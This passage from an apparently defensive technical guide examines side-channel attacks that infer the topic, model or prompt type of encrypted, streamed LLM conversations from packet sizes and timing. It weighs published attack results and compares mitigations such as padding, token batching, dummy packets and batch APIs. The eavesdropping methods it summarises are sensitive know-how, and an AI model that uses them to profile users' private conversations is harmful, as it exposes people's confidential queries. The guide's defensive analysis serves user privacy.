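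All these results predate the providers' fixes. McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced protections that August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, so the scores for those companies' models do not describe their current services. But some providers declined to act, and Zhang and colleagues later recovered topics despite existing defences.

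### How far to trust the one-in-10,000 projection

The most alarming result is the 100% precision when one conversation in 10,000 is on the target subject, which would let an observer search a whole country's traffic with no false alarms. High AUPRC scores don't guarantee such precision, because about 46% of the conversations used to calculate them were on the target subject. For GPT-4o on Microsoft's servers, the AUPRC was about 90%, but the projected precision was 1.1%, even for an observer who needed to catch only one target conversation in twenty.

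With 10,000 unrelated conversations to every one on the subject, the earlier formula for precision, with recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f*, becomes

*r* / (*r* + 10,000*f*).

Precision equals 100% only if the false-alarm rate, *f*, is zero. McDonald and Bar Or saw no false alarms at the relevant thresholds, but a classifier with a low false-alarm rate will often raise none in a small test. The chance of seeing none among *n* independent conversations is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, or about e^(−*fn*). This drops to 5% when *fn* is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on *f* after a test without false alarms is about 3/*n*.

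McDonald and Bar Or do not state how many unrelated conversations they used for testing. They describe keeping back a fifth of the money-laundering questions, and assign all the Quora questions to training and validation. Suppose, generously, that all 11,716 unrelated conversations had been test data. The upper bound would be 3/11,716, or about 0.026%, and at 20% recall the precision could be as low as

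0.2 / (0.2 + 2.56) ≈ 7%.

The projections themselves suggest that the test was smaller. Four models have a projected precision of 10.5% at 50% recall. A single false alarm among 2,343 conversations, a fifth of the 11,716, would give exactly this:

0.5 / (0.5 + 10,000/2,343) ≈ 10.5%.

Three false alarms would give a projected precision of 3.8% and four would give 2.8%, and both values appear in the same column of the original table. If there were about 2,343 unrelated test conversations, the 100% precision projected at 20% recall is also compatible with a precision of 1.5%, and one false alarm would have reduced the projection to 4.5%.

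These are lower limits, and the true precision may be much higher, but there are too few data to tell. To show with 95% confidence that precision is at least 50% at 20% recall, someone would have to test about 150,000 unrelated conversations and get no false alarms.

In Microsoft's announcement, McDonald and Bar Or call the precision figures projections, "inherently limited by the volume and diversity of our collected data", and in the full paper they advise reading them conservatively. They still consider the threat practical because so many models gave similar results.

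The diversity of the questions may matter as much as their number. Many of the 100 target questions are near copies of one another ("Hey, is money laundering illegal?", "So, is it illegal to launder money?"), so the test versions closely resembled those in training. Few of the Quora questions are likely to be about fraud, tax evasion or banking law. The results therefore do not show whether the classifier could distinguish money laundering from related subjects, which would probably cause the false alarms in real traffic.

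The paper has a good reply to the doubts about precision: an observer can watch the same person repeatedly. This helps even a classifier that misses most conversations on the subject. Suppose the false-alarm rate is the pessimistic 0.026%, recall is 20%, each user has ten conversations, and one user in 10,000 asks about the subject. An observer who picks out only users with two or more flagged conversations would find 62% of those who ask about it, and more than 95% of the users picked out would be correctly identified. These figures again rest on the doubtful assumption that the errors are independent.

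Abuse is a common subject on the legal-advice site, so an observer there would not face a low base rate. The observer would still have to distinguish abuse from rent disputes and wills, which users discuss on the same site with the same instructions to the model. Testing a classifier on Quora questions cannot measure how often it would confuse these subjects.

### Recognising the model and the kind of prompt

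In their September 2026 benchmark, Pouryousef and colleagues asked what a trace reveals about the model and the general kind of request. They sent 60 prompts to each of ten models 100 times, for a total of 60,000 exchanges. The prompts were of six kinds: summarising, writing code, mathematics, logic puzzles, technical explanations and requests that a model should refuse.

The classifier named the right one of ten models in 95.7% of cases on prompts it had not seen (the abstract gives 97.7%). With 20 models, accuracy was still 92.2%. It could almost always distinguish two models built on the same base, one of which had further training in science, so the trace reflects the whole system in use and not just the underlying design.

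Bursts, which are unbroken runs of packets in one direction, carried most of the information. Burst statistics alone gave 94.2% accuracy, compared with 87.8% for the sizes of single packets and 66.5% for timing. Pouryousef and colleagues also estimated how much information leaked without relying on a particular classifier. Identifying one of ten equally likely models takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. Burst sizes supplied about 3.02 bits, and delays between packets supplied 1.68.

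The 3.02 bits concern only which model is answering, so they do not mean that an observer learns 90% of what there is to know about a conversation. Some of this information may have nothing to do with language, because the size of the smallest burst hardly varied within a model but took eight different values across the ten models. Pouryousef and colleagues think this may come from metadata or closing messages in the serving software. For example, if every message included the model's name, names of different lengths would have that effect.

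The kind of prompt was harder to recognise than the model. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each model on 48 of the prompts and tested it on the other 12, rotating until every prompt had been in the test. They used only the traffic from the answer, not from the user's request. Accuracy averaged 67.4%, against 16.7% for guessing. Delays alone gave 55.4% and packet sizes alone 49.1%, so timing matters more here than it did for recognising the model. Summaries were the easiest to recognise, at 80%. The classifiers recognised code only 53% of the time and often mistook it for mathematics, which also tends to produce long answers in steps.

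The abstract gives a higher figure, 76.7%, which was quoted earlier. Pouryousef and colleagues repeat it in their introduction but do not explain how they obtained it, and it matches none of their detailed results for kinds of prompt. Including the requests as well as the answers does not account for the difference, because accuracy was then 65.1%. The 67.4% figure is the better one to rely on, because they describe the test behind it and every test prompt was new to the classifier. It is an average, and accuracy varied widely between models, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points.

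The benchmark has only ten prompts of each kind, so its result for new prompts rests on a small sample of what people ask. Collecting a hundred answers to one prompt helps show how much one model's answers vary, but it doesn't broaden that sample. The models were all open, and most were small, with about 3 to 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). Pouryousef and colleagues ran them on their own server. A commercial provider's traffic passes through shared machines and a long network path, which could blur the delays or add other patterns.

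A real observer would also encounter models missing from the training data and requests that fit none of the six kinds, and this type of classifier would still give each of them one of its labels.

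## Padding, token batching and dummy packets

A provider can change the trace of an answer before anyone records it. Its server can make packets larger, combine them, add empty ones or send them at set times. Each of these methods hides some clues and leaves others. Liu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage*, split the information that a trace *Y* gives away about its hidden content *X* into three parts:

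*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *I*(*X*; size) + *I*(*X*; direction | size) + *I*(*X*; time | size, direction)

The first term is what packet sizes reveal on their own, the second is what directions add once the sizes are known, and the third is what arrival times add after that. If a server makes all packets the same size, the first term drops to zero. The other two may grow, because information that sizes and times both carried is now counted only under times. Tor, for example, packs its traffic into cells of 512 bytes. In recordings of visits to 95 websites over Tor, Liu and colleagues found that sizes revealed almost nothing, while directions still added 0.637 bits. They also describe a 2023 review of nine defences for website traffic, most of which gave less protection than their inventors had claimed.

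### What each method hides

In a streamed answer nearly all packets travel towards the user, so sizes and times matter most.

| Method | What the server does | What it hides | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Adds a random number of bytes to each packet | The exact size of a single packet | The number and timing of packets, and roughly the total size |
| Fixed-size padding | Fills every packet up to the same size | All differences in size | The number and timing of packets |
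| Token batching | Waits for several tokens and sends them together | The lengths of single tokens and the gaps between them | The size of each batch, the gaps between batches, the total size |
| Packet splitting | Sends the tokens from one round of speculative decoding separately, spread over time | How many guesses the model accepted in that round | The length of each token and the total number |
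| Dummy packets | Sends extra packets without content | The exact number and spacing of the real packets | The start and end of the answer, and roughly its length |
| Constant-rate sending | Sends one packet of fixed size at every tick of a clock, with or without text in it | Sizes, gaps and groups | When the stream starts and ends |
| Differentially private shaping | Sends a partly random amount of data at every tick | Most of the difference between similar streams | A small difference, whose limit the operator sets |

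Fixed-size padding works only if the server pads the whole packet. Wei and colleagues padded each token to the same size but did not change the number of tokens per packet. At temperature 0.3, their classifier still recognised 40% to 50% of the 50 medical questions with LADE and about 80% with BiLD, compared with 2% for guessing. To hide the number of tokens, the server has to pad every packet to the size of the largest possible group of tokens.

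A designer who batches tokens has to choose between sending a fixed number at a time and sending at fixed intervals. A server that sends tokens five at a time still reveals how long each five took. One that sends whatever it has every half second produces regular gaps, but the size of each packet then varies with the model's speed, and padding can hide that variation.

Wei and colleagues proposed packet splitting but did not test it. If the model accepts four guesses in one round, the server sends the four tokens one after another while the next round is running. An observer might still count the packets in each round, so the server also has to limit the number it sends per round and carry the rest over to later rounds, which delays the text. Packet splitting does not hide token lengths, so it needs padding too.

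Delaying the start of an answer needs similar care. *Mirage* (2026) describes a defence against customers who time replies to learn about other people's prompts. If a server holds back the first token while the model keeps working, later tokens pile up and then arrive in a burst that can reveal the delay. The defence instead delays the whole stream and preserves the gaps between tokens. This can hide the first-token latency, but an observer on the network still sees the gaps.

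Sending packets at a constant rate also hides differences in the gaps between them. Suppose a server sends one token every 50 milliseconds and ends every stream at a multiple of ten seconds. An answer of 250 tokens takes 12.5 seconds, and the server then sends dummy packets until the 20-second mark. This adds 60% to the number of packets, and an observer learns only that the answer had between 200 and 400 tokens. Liu and colleagues give an overhead of more than 100% for BuFLO, a well-known constant-rate scheme for website traffic. If the server sends tokens more slowly than the model generates them, the user also has to wait for the queued text.

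Differential privacy comes from statistics, where it limits how much a published table can reveal about any one person. For traffic, the designer takes two streams, *x* and *x*′, that an observer should find hard to tell apart. For every set *S* of traces that the observer could record, the shaped traffic has to satisfy

P(trace of *x* is in *S*) ≤ e^ε · P(trace of *x*′ is in *S*) + δ.

When ε and δ are small, both streams produce any trace with nearly the same probability. If δ is zero, a trace can multiply the observer's odds in favour of *x* by at most e^ε. With ε = 1, odds of one to 10,000 could rise to at most 2.7 to 10,000. This limit applies to every possible classifier. Repeated observation weakens the limit. Ten recordings with ε = 1 each could multiply the odds by up to e^10, or about 22,000.

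NetShaper, which Sabzi, Vora and colleagues presented at USENIX Security 2024, applies differential privacy to network traffic. McDonald and Bar Or describe it as a separate machine on the network path that shapes sizes and timing at regular intervals and can protect several applications at once. Its operator can choose more privacy or less overhead. As with all differential privacy, the guarantee covers only streams that differ by no more than a set amount. Covering a two-line answer and a two-page answer with the same guarantee takes much more noise than covering two answers of similar length. McDonald and Bar Or did not test NetShaper on language-model traffic.

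### Where the padding goes

A streamed message has several layers, and a server can pad any of them.

The simplest place to add padding is the JSON object, the structured text that carries each piece of the answer. The server adds a field of meaningless characters, which the receiving program ignores, although a program that accepts only the fields it knows may fail. Zhang and colleagues consider such compatibility problems a bigger obstacle than the work of adding the field. The characters should be random because, if the connection uses compression, a thousand copies of the same letter shrink to almost nothing.

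HTTP/2 divides a response into frames, and each data frame can include up to 255 bytes of padding. TLS 1.3 lets the sender add zero bytes to a record before encrypting it. In both cases the receiving software removes the padding before the application sees the text, so the padding cannot interfere with JSON parsing.

The next machine that decrypts the traffic removes any padding in a frame or record. Many services put a load balancer or content-delivery network in front of their servers. This machine has a separate connection to the customer, so it would have to add its own padding. Padding in a JSON field passes through because it is part of the content, but an application that forwards only the text to its own users will drop it.

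### Random padding over a whole answer

Suppose a server adds between 0 and 48 bytes to every packet, with every whole number equally likely. The average is 24 bytes. The standard deviation, which measures how far the padding typically strays from that average, is

√((49² − 1) / 12) ≈ 14.1 bytes.

Now take two answers of 250 packets each, one token to a packet. The tokens average four letters in one answer and six in the other. In a single packet, 14 bytes of random variation easily bury a difference of two letters. Over the whole answer, the difference adds up to 500 bytes. The padding adds up as well, to about 6,000 bytes, but the observer can subtract this average. What remains is the random part, and much of it cancels out:

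√250 × 14.1 ≈ 224 bytes.

The usual totals for the two answers differ by more than twice the variation in a single recording's total. An observer who knows the usual total for each answer and picks the closer one will be right about 87% of the time. Averaging four recordings of the same answer reduces the variation to 112 bytes, and the observer will then be right about 99% of the time.

Over *n* packets, the difference grows in proportion to *n* but the noise only in proportion to √*n*, so the same padding protects long answers less well than short ones. To hide the 500-byte difference as thoroughly as the two letters in one packet, the server would have to add up to about 775 bytes to every packet.

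The example leaves out one factor that makes the observer's task harder and one that makes it easier. A model rarely gives exactly the same answer twice, and this variation adds noise. But most answers also differ in their number of packets, which random padding does not hide.

### Measured effects and costs

Wei and colleagues tested padding against an observer who had recorded each of the 50 questions 20 times. The table gives the share of questions that the classifier recognised at temperature 0.8. The figures in brackets show how many times larger the text part of the packets became.

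| Scheme | No padding | 0 to 6 bytes | 0 to 12 bytes | 0 to 24 bytes | 0 to 48 bytes | Always 1,024 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LADE | 65.6% | 25.6% (1.5) | 13.6% (2.0) | 8.4% (3.1) | 3.6% (5.1) | 3.2% (230) |
| BiLD | 49.2% | 26.8% (1.7) | 11.6% (2.3) | 5.2% (3.6) | 4.8% (6.3) | 2.0% (230) |
| REST | 100% | 90.4% (1.9) | 75.6% (2.8) | 48.0% (4.6) | 27.2% (8.2) | 2.0% (230) |

Random padding of up to 48 bytes nearly defeated the attack on LADE and BiLD. REST produces a much more regular pattern, so the classifier still recognised more than a quarter of the questions. On questions that all began with the same words, it recognised 34.4% with REST, even though the text part had become 8.7 times as large.

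Padding adds proportionally less traffic than Wei and colleagues' figures suggest, because they counted only the text and not the rest of each packet. In Cloudflare's example about Portugal, a 95-byte packet carried four letters. An average of 24 bytes of padding would enlarge that packet by 25%. Padding the text to 1,024 bytes would make the packet about 12 times as large, which is still a large increase but far less than 230 times.

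Token batching adds no bytes but makes the user wait. When Wei and colleagues held tokens back for 20 rounds, attack accuracy fell from 65% to 9.2% for LADE, from 49.2% to 11.2% for BiLD and from 100% to 52% for REST. In Pouryousef and colleagues' benchmark, the typical gap between packets was 19 to 52 milliseconds, depending on the model. At that speed, 20 rounds take 0.4 to 1 second, so the text would appear in noticeable jumps. Five rounds would take at most about a quarter of a second.

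McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences against their classifiers, which detect questions about money laundering. The three results below are for GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was highly exposed and the defences helped it less than they helped other models.

| Method | Host | AUPRC without | AUPRC with | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Microsoft | 97.5% | 92.9% | A few more bytes per message |
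| Batches of five tokens | OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text arrives in larger steps |
| Dummy packets | OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

The reductions range from 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points. McDonald and Bar Or tested padding in operation by collecting new traffic from Microsoft's servers with it on and off. They simulated token batching and dummy packets by editing existing recordings.

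In McDonald and Bar Or's simulations, batches of five or more tokens removed most of the risk for most of the other models they tried. Real services that sent several tokens at a time were less well protected. The best classifier scored 99% on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which sent about 4.4 tokens per message, and 91.2% on Claude 3 Haiku, which sent about six. It still scored 83.5% on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which sent about 55. The simulation always joined the same number of packets, whereas a live server may send whatever has accumulated, which makes the number of tokens in each message a clue. That might explain part of the gap, but McDonald and Bar Or did not investigate it.

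The dummy packets had realistic sizes and random waiting times that averaged half the usual gap between real packets. The benefit varied widely. When the attack used only packet sizes, its score fell from 90.0% to 72.1% for Grok 3 mini and from 87.8% to 70.8% for DeepSeek R1 on Microsoft's servers. The score for GPT-4o mini fell only from 98.2% to 93.8%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no improvement.

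Zhang and colleagues simulated dummy packets by inserting copies of real packets at random positions. Their classifier chose among ten medical or legal topics, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Service and subject | 10% dummies | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek API, legal | 94.4% | 93.9% | 23.7% | 12.2% |
| DeepSeek API, medical | 98.2% | 98.0% | 22.5% | 14.6% |
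| Chatbot built on GPT, legal | 92.5% | 89.9% | 90.1% | 38.6% |
| Chatbot built on GPT, medical | 94.5% | 95.8% | 82.5% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3 on vLLM, legal | 81.7% | 77.1% | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3 on vLLM, medical | 92.3% | 30.0% | 24.0% | 31.9% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that dummy packets had little effect, since accuracy fell by only 2% on average at rates up to 20%. Accuracy collapsed at higher rates, which at most doubled the traffic, but there is reason to doubt that this makes dummy packets a strong defence. In the last row, accuracy was 68.8% with 1% dummies and 94.0% with 5%, and extra dummies cannot have made the topics easier to recognise. The training was apparently unstable, so some of the low figures may mean that this classifier failed to learn, not that the dummies hid the information. McDonald and Bar Or added more dummies than Zhang and colleagues did and still got a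 score of 93.3% on GPT-4o mini.

The same simulation suggests that padding is enough when the number of tokens per packet barely varies. Zhang and colleagues report that padding reduces the attack to what it can learn from that number. On the GPT-4o API, where about 98% of packets held exactly two tokens, accuracy was 10% to 11%, the same as guessing. DeepSeek's model predicts several tokens at once, and its packets held one, two or three. From those counts alone, the classifiers identified 73% of medical topics and 54% of legal ones. They did not use the exact delays, which padding also leaves in place.

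Pouryousef and colleagues removed all packet-size statistics from their classifier of prompt types, and its accuracy fell only from 67.4% to 59.0%. They did not test padding itself, which could have a larger effect because it would also change some of the remaining statistics, including total volume and data rate.

### The padding fields in use

Cloudflare followed a proposal by Weiss and colleagues and added a field called "p", containing a string of random length, to each streamed message. Mistral's field is also called "p", while OpenAI's is called "obfuscation". Microsoft uses a copy of OpenAI's field for models on its Azure cloud service.

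McDonald and Bar Or describe OpenAI's and Microsoft's fields as random in length too. But according to *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, a page of documentation for one of OpenAI's programming libraries, the random characters are there to "normalize payload sizes", which means making the sizes more uniform. In a GPT-5 answer that the API streamed in November 2025, the field held 11 characters next to "J", four next to " Tolkien" and three next to "Adventure", so text and padding totalled 12 characters each time. Excluding the field's name and punctuation, every message was a multiple of 16 bytes long, including the longer ones at the beginning and end.

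In that answer, OpenAI used fixed-size padding in steps of 16 bytes. The padding characters were random, but their number depended on the length of the text. An observer could not recover the token lengths by averaging over many packets or recordings, because nearly all the messages had the same size. The observer could still see the number and timing of the messages, and would notice a piece of text longer than 12 characters, because it would push the message up to the next step. OpenAI may have changed the field since then, and other providers' fields may work differently.

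The field added about 24 bytes to a message of about 265, or 9%. API users get this padding by default and can turn it off by setting `include_obfuscation` to false. OpenAI suggests this for people who want to save bandwidth and trust the network between their application and the API. Encryption alone does not justify that trust, and saving 9% is a poor reason to turn the padding off on a link where somebody else could record the traffic.

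An API user also can't assume that the padding is on. In August 2026, OpenAI's API reference page *Chat Completions streaming events* did not list "obfuscation" among the fields of a message. The server may send the field anyway, which a user can check by inspecting their own stream.

Zhang and colleagues found stronger protection on the vendors' own chat pages for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which combined token batching with padding so that an observer saw only packets of several thousand bytes. They considered this the only fully defended set-up of the seven common ones they examined, and they did not try to attack it.

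### Whether padded traffic is still a practical risk

McDonald and Bar Or judged that padding on Microsoft's servers had probably removed the practical risk under current techniques, although their classifier still scored 92.9%. They did not publish a projected precision for the padded traffic, so the closest comparison is their main experiment, where the best classifier scored 93.4% on the same model without padding. If one conversation in 10,000 were on the subject, its projected precision would be 2.3% at 10% recall and 1.5% at 20% recall. At 5% recall it would be 100%, but that figure comes from a small test with no false alarms. An observer who screened general traffic this way would mostly flag the wrong people, which supports the researchers' judgement.

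The judgement is much weaker for specialised services. The area under the precision-recall curve is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. Suppose about 46% of the padded test conversations were on the subject, as in the main experiment. A flag with 92.9% precision then multiplies the odds that a conversation is on the subject by

(0.929 / 0.071) / (0.46 / 0.54) ≈ 15.

If one conversation in 10,000 is on the target subject, about 0.15% of the classifier's flags are correct. If one in five is, as with abuse on the legal-advice site, about 79% are correct, assuming the classifier distinguishes abuse from the site's other subjects as well as it distinguished money laundering from Quora questions.

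The 92.9% may also be too low, because McDonald and Bar Or attacked the padded traffic only with LightGBM, the decision-tree classifier, whereas an observer would use whichever classifier worked best. On the same model in the main experiment, LightGBM scored 91.3% and DistilBERT 93.4%.

LightGBM scored 91.3% on unpadded traffic in the main experiment and 97.5% in the later one, where it scored 92.9% on padded traffic. The padded traffic was therefore easier to classify than the unpadded traffic in the main experiment. McDonald and Bar Or do not explain why the unpadded score rose between experiments by more than padding lowered it. A change in Microsoft's servers or in the amount of data may have been the cause. A provider can't expect padding to lower the score by the same few points on its own service.

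Combining methods would protect users better than making one of them stronger, and it can save bandwidth. Suppose a model produces 50 tokens a second and the server sends each in a message of about 290 bytes, as in the GPT-5 answer. An answer of 250 tokens then takes five seconds and about 72,500 bytes. If the server instead sends one packet of exactly 1,024 bytes every half second, the same answer takes ten packets and 10,240 bytes, about a seventh as much. Most of the original traffic was wrapping, and batching removes more bytes than padding adds. Text that does not fit waits for the next packet, and if there is no text, the server sends a dummy packet. An observer would still see when the answer started and, to the nearest half second, how long it took. The user would see the text arrive in steps of about 25 tokens. None of the studies above tested this combination on live traffic, so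 a provider would have to measure how much the remaining clues reveal.

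## Choices in the API call: streaming, request batching and message length

An API user decides whether to stream the answer, when to send the request, how long to make it and what form the answer should take. All of these choices affect the trace on the upstream link, though the user cannot control how the provider pads its packets.

One of the choices is batching, a word with three meanings in this field:

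- Token batching puts several tokens of one answer into one message. The provider usually controls it.
- Request batching means that the API user collects several requests and sends them together, or hands them to the provider as one delayed job.
- Server-side batching keeps the provider's chips busy. A chip works on many customers' answers at once, and each answer still travels to its own customer in its own messages.

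Only token batching and request batching reliably change what an observer sees. Server-side batching may make the timing less regular, but a "batch size" setting in serving software does not hide users' traffic.

### Turning streaming off

With streaming off, the server finishes the answer before sending it as a single response. The observer no longer sees the size of each piece or the gaps between pieces, which most of the attacks described so far depend on. A long response still takes several packets, but the network fills them up to a fixed maximum size, so their boundaries don't correspond to tokens.

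Without streaming, an observer still sees the size of the request, the total size of the answer and the time it took. The total can even be more exact than with streaming, because OpenAI's padding field, for example, is used only in streamed messages. Unless the server compresses the response, an observer can subtract the size of the wrapper and get the length of the text almost to the byte.

The user also has to wait. At 50 tokens a second, a report of 2,000 tokens appears only after 40 seconds.

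Anthropic's *Claude API errors* warns that a request for a very long answer can time out on the server or lose its connection, because some networks drop idle connections. Anthropic's programming library checks that a non-streamed request is unlikely to take more than ten minutes. It also turns on TCP keep-alive, which sends small packets to hold an idle connection open. For longer answers, Anthropic recommends streaming or its batch service.

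The same page describes a function that collects a streamed answer and returns one complete message, identical to the result of a non-streaming call. The program never handles a partial answer, but the pieces still cross the network one by one. A developer therefore has to check the request or the traffic to find out whether an answer is streamed.

### What the length of an answer gives away

*Time Will Tell* (Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, 2024) studied what an observer can learn when responses are not streamed. The observer sits between an application and its user, knows what the application does, and can practise on it with an ordinary account. Because a model produces tokens one at a time, the response time is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. The correlation between the two was at least 0.987 for every model tested on the researchers' own machine.

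They first tried to find out which language a translation service was translating into. Tokenizers split some languages into many more tokens than others, and the same sentence takes up more bytes in some languages than in others. The observer therefore computes two ratios:

bytes per token = *L*(output) / *n*, which is proportional to *L*(output) / *t*

length ratio = *L*(output) / *L*(input)

The researchers collected 1,000 translations into each language to learn its typical ratios, then matched a user's requests to the closest language. They sent the requests from Ohio to a server in Oregon. After 50 requests from one user, they identified the language correctly 76% to 83% of the time on average, depending on the translation model, compared with about 10% for random guessing. Accuracy for Chinese and Russian was 100% on all three models. The Romance languages were harder to tell apart,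 and accuracy for Portuguese was only 34% on one model. In a version of the test with exact token counts, accuracy was 48% after one request, 66% after ten and 82.5% after 50.

A language can identify a person's origin, which may be the most sensitive fact about a user of an immigration or asylum service.

The other test concerned classifiers that give one of two labels and then explain the choice. Models tend to explain one label at greater length than the other. On 12 tasks, the number of tokens was enough to identify Gemma 2 9B's chosen label 63% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The success rate depended heavily on the sample answers that developers often include in the prompt. When the sample explanations were longer for the label that already tended to get long ones, the rate rose to 79%. When they were shorter for that label, it fell to 55% on average but was still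 75% on one task, so a developer who tries to balance the lengths this way has to test the result.

GPT-4o was more exposed when the observer knew the exact token count, which revealed the label 87% of the time on five tasks. Response time correlated only weakly with that count (0.37), mainly because the load on OpenAI's servers kept changing. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie corrected for the load by sending their own requests every minute from another network in the same city, and then recovered the label 74.7% of the time.

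Noisy timing offers less protection than this drop suggests. The attack on GPT-4o's labels used only the size of the request and the response time. A real observer also sees the size of the response, which measures the length of the explanation directly and does not depend on the server's load.

### Answers of equal length

The surest remedy is to make the length independent of the content. If the legal-advice service only needs to sort questions by subject, it can ask for a one-letter code with no explanation, instead of a word such as "abuse" or "tenancy". A structured answer should always include every field, and each field's possible values should be the same length. A yes-or-no field can use `1` and `0`, because `true` and `false` differ in length by one byte. If staff need explanations, the service can request them later for every case, in a batch.

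Asking the model to write to a fixed length is less reliable. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie changed "Provide an explanation" to "Provide a 60-word explanation" on three tasks with strong leaks. The attack's success rate fell from 88.2% to 61.9% on GPT-4o, but rose slightly on Gemma 2 9B, from 79.3% to 80.3%. A cap on the number of tokens doesn't equalise lengths either, because it shortens only the long answers.

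Even a one-letter answer can take a variable amount of time. Many current models reason before they answer, and users cannot turn this off on some of them, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A user can keep the reasoning out of the response, which removes its bytes, but a question that needs more reasoning will still take longer. Hiding this difference requires releasing answers on a schedule. The API user can do this when passing answers on, but cannot delay the provider's reply on the upstream link.

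Translations have no fixed format, but they can be delayed or padded. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie estimate that delaying every translation until the slowest language would have finished adds 93% to the average response time on a model whose tokenizer favours English, and about 13% on two models built for many languages. Padding every translation to the length of the longest language would add 67% and 108% to the size in bytes.

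### The size of the request

A client usually sends a request all at once, so an observer can easily measure its total size. Pouryousef and colleagues trained a classifier on request traffic alone to distinguish the six kinds of prompt in their benchmark. It was right 51.7% of the time on prompts it had not seen, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

| Kind of prompt | Median size of the encrypted request |
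|---|---|
| Summarising | 1,388 bytes |
| Technical explanation | 283 bytes |
| Logic puzzle | 146.5 bytes |
| Writing code | 131 bytes |
| Request the model should refuse | 95.5 bytes |
| Mathematics | 77.5 bytes |

A request for a summary has to include the text to be summarised, so its length makes it stand out. The other differences partly reflect how the researchers happened to word their few prompts, and they treat prompt length as a shortcut that a user could change without changing the task. In an application with long standard instructions, every request would be larger, but an observer could subtract the length of those instructions.

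Many programs resend the whole conversation with each new question, so each request is longer than the one before by the length of the last answer plus the new question. An observer can therefore estimate an answer's length from how much larger the next request is, even if the provider padded the answer.

An API user can prevent both by padding requests to a few fixed sizes, or size classes. With *k* classes, the size of one request reveals at most log₂(*k*) bits. *Reducing Metadata Leakage from Encrypted Files and Communication with PURBs* (2018) measures leakage in this way and compares several rules for choosing the sizes. Its own proposal, Padmé, rounds a length *L* up to a multiple of 2^(*E* − *S*), where

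*E* = ⌊log₂ *L*⌋ and *S* = ⌊log₂ *E*⌋ + 1.

For *L* = 9, *E* is 3 and *S* is 2, so the rule rounds 9 up to the next multiple of 2, which is 10. This 11% increase is the largest possible, and the maximum percentage increase falls as messages grow. The table applies the rules to requests of 1,024 to 65,536 bytes.

| Rule | Possible sizes | Maximum leak per request | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|
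| No padding | 64,513 | 16.0 bits | 0% |
| Next multiple of 1,024 bytes | 64 | 6.0 bits | nearly 100% |
| Padmé | 97 | 6.6 bits | 6% |
| Next power of two | 7 | 2.8 bits | nearly 100% |
| Always 65,536 bytes | 1 | 0 bits | 6,300% |

Padmé suits collections that range from short messages to films, where doubling the size of a large file would add a lot of data. Prompts are small, so padding them to powers of two hides much more about their length and adds a few kilobytes. If lengths are spread evenly within each size class, this adds about a third more bytes on average. Making the smallest class large also helps. In the benchmark, powers of two alone would have put the six median requests in four different classes, whereas a minimum of 2,048 bytes would have put them all in one.

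The limit applies to each request separately, so 20 requests with four size classes could reveal up to 40 bits. But repeating a prompt gives the same padded size, so an observer can't average the padding away as they could with random padding.

Padding is better placed as spaces between the request's JSON fields than in the prompt, where it would add tokens and might affect the answer. JSON allows any number of these spaces, and the provider's software discards them before the text reaches the model. This works only if the client does not compress its requests.

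### Sending requests on a schedule

The time of a request can matter as much as its size, particularly if the observer knows when a certain person was online. The application can obscure the exact time by queueing requests and sending them all every *T* seconds, which delays each by *T*/2 on average and by at most *T*.

How much batching hides depends on the traffic. If requests arrive independently at an average rate of λ per second and the application queues them for *T* seconds, the chance that a given request goes out alone is e^(−λ*T*). A service with 360 requests an hour and a one-minute queue sends about six at a time, and only 0.25% of requests go out alone. If traffic falls to six requests an hour at night, 90% do. The application could fill the gaps with dummy requests, but it would have to pay for the answers.

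The requests in such a queue are still separate exchanges, each with its own size and answer, so the queue works best with size classes and without streaming. An average delay of 30 seconds is also too long for most conversations.

The large providers offer batch endpoints for work that can wait longer. The user uploads many requests as one job and later downloads all the answers. Anthropic's *Batch processing*, OpenAI's *Batch API* and Google's *Batch API* all list prices at half the normal rate. Microsoft's *Getting started with Azure OpenAI batch deployments* describes the same discount and a target of finishing within 24 hours.

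| Provider and date of terms | Usual time | Cut-off | Largest batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, December 2026 | Under 1 hour for most batches | 24 hours | 100,000 requests or 256 MB |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Often under 24 hours | 24 hours | 50,000 requests or 200 MB |
| Google, June 2026 | Mostly much less than 24 hours | 48 hours | 2 GB input file |

The batch discount may be worth less to an application that already pays a reduced price for repeated instructions. Anthropic combines the two discounts, while Google Cloud's *Batch inference with Gemini* says that its 90% discount for reused text replaces the batch discount.

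Batch endpoints don't stream answers. Anthropic rejects batch requests that ask for streaming, and OpenAI's *Batch API FAQ* says results come back as files. Anthropic advises users to stream large results files, but the text is already finished by then, so the download's timing doesn't reflect how fast the model wrote it.

When requests are sent as a batch, an observer sees one large upload and one large download, and can't tell how long any single prompt or answer was. A batch with only one request doesn't hide these lengths. An observer may also be able to tell how long the job took, because the providers' sample programs check every minute or so whether it has finished. Google can instead notify the user's server as soon as a job ends, but an observer can see that message too. Downloading the results at the same hour every day avoids both the repeated checks and the notification.

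Batching creates a privacy risk because the provider has to store the prompts and answers. Anthropic keeps them for up to 29 days unless the user deletes the batch earlier. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Batch processing* also listed batches as ineligible for zero data retention, an arrangement under which the company does not keep a customer's data. OpenAI deletes output files after 30 days by default and lets users shorten this to one hour, but that setting does not cover the uploaded file of prompts. A user who worries more about a court order or a break-in at the provider than about someone eavesdropping on the network may be better off with ordinary calls.

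### A nightly summary job

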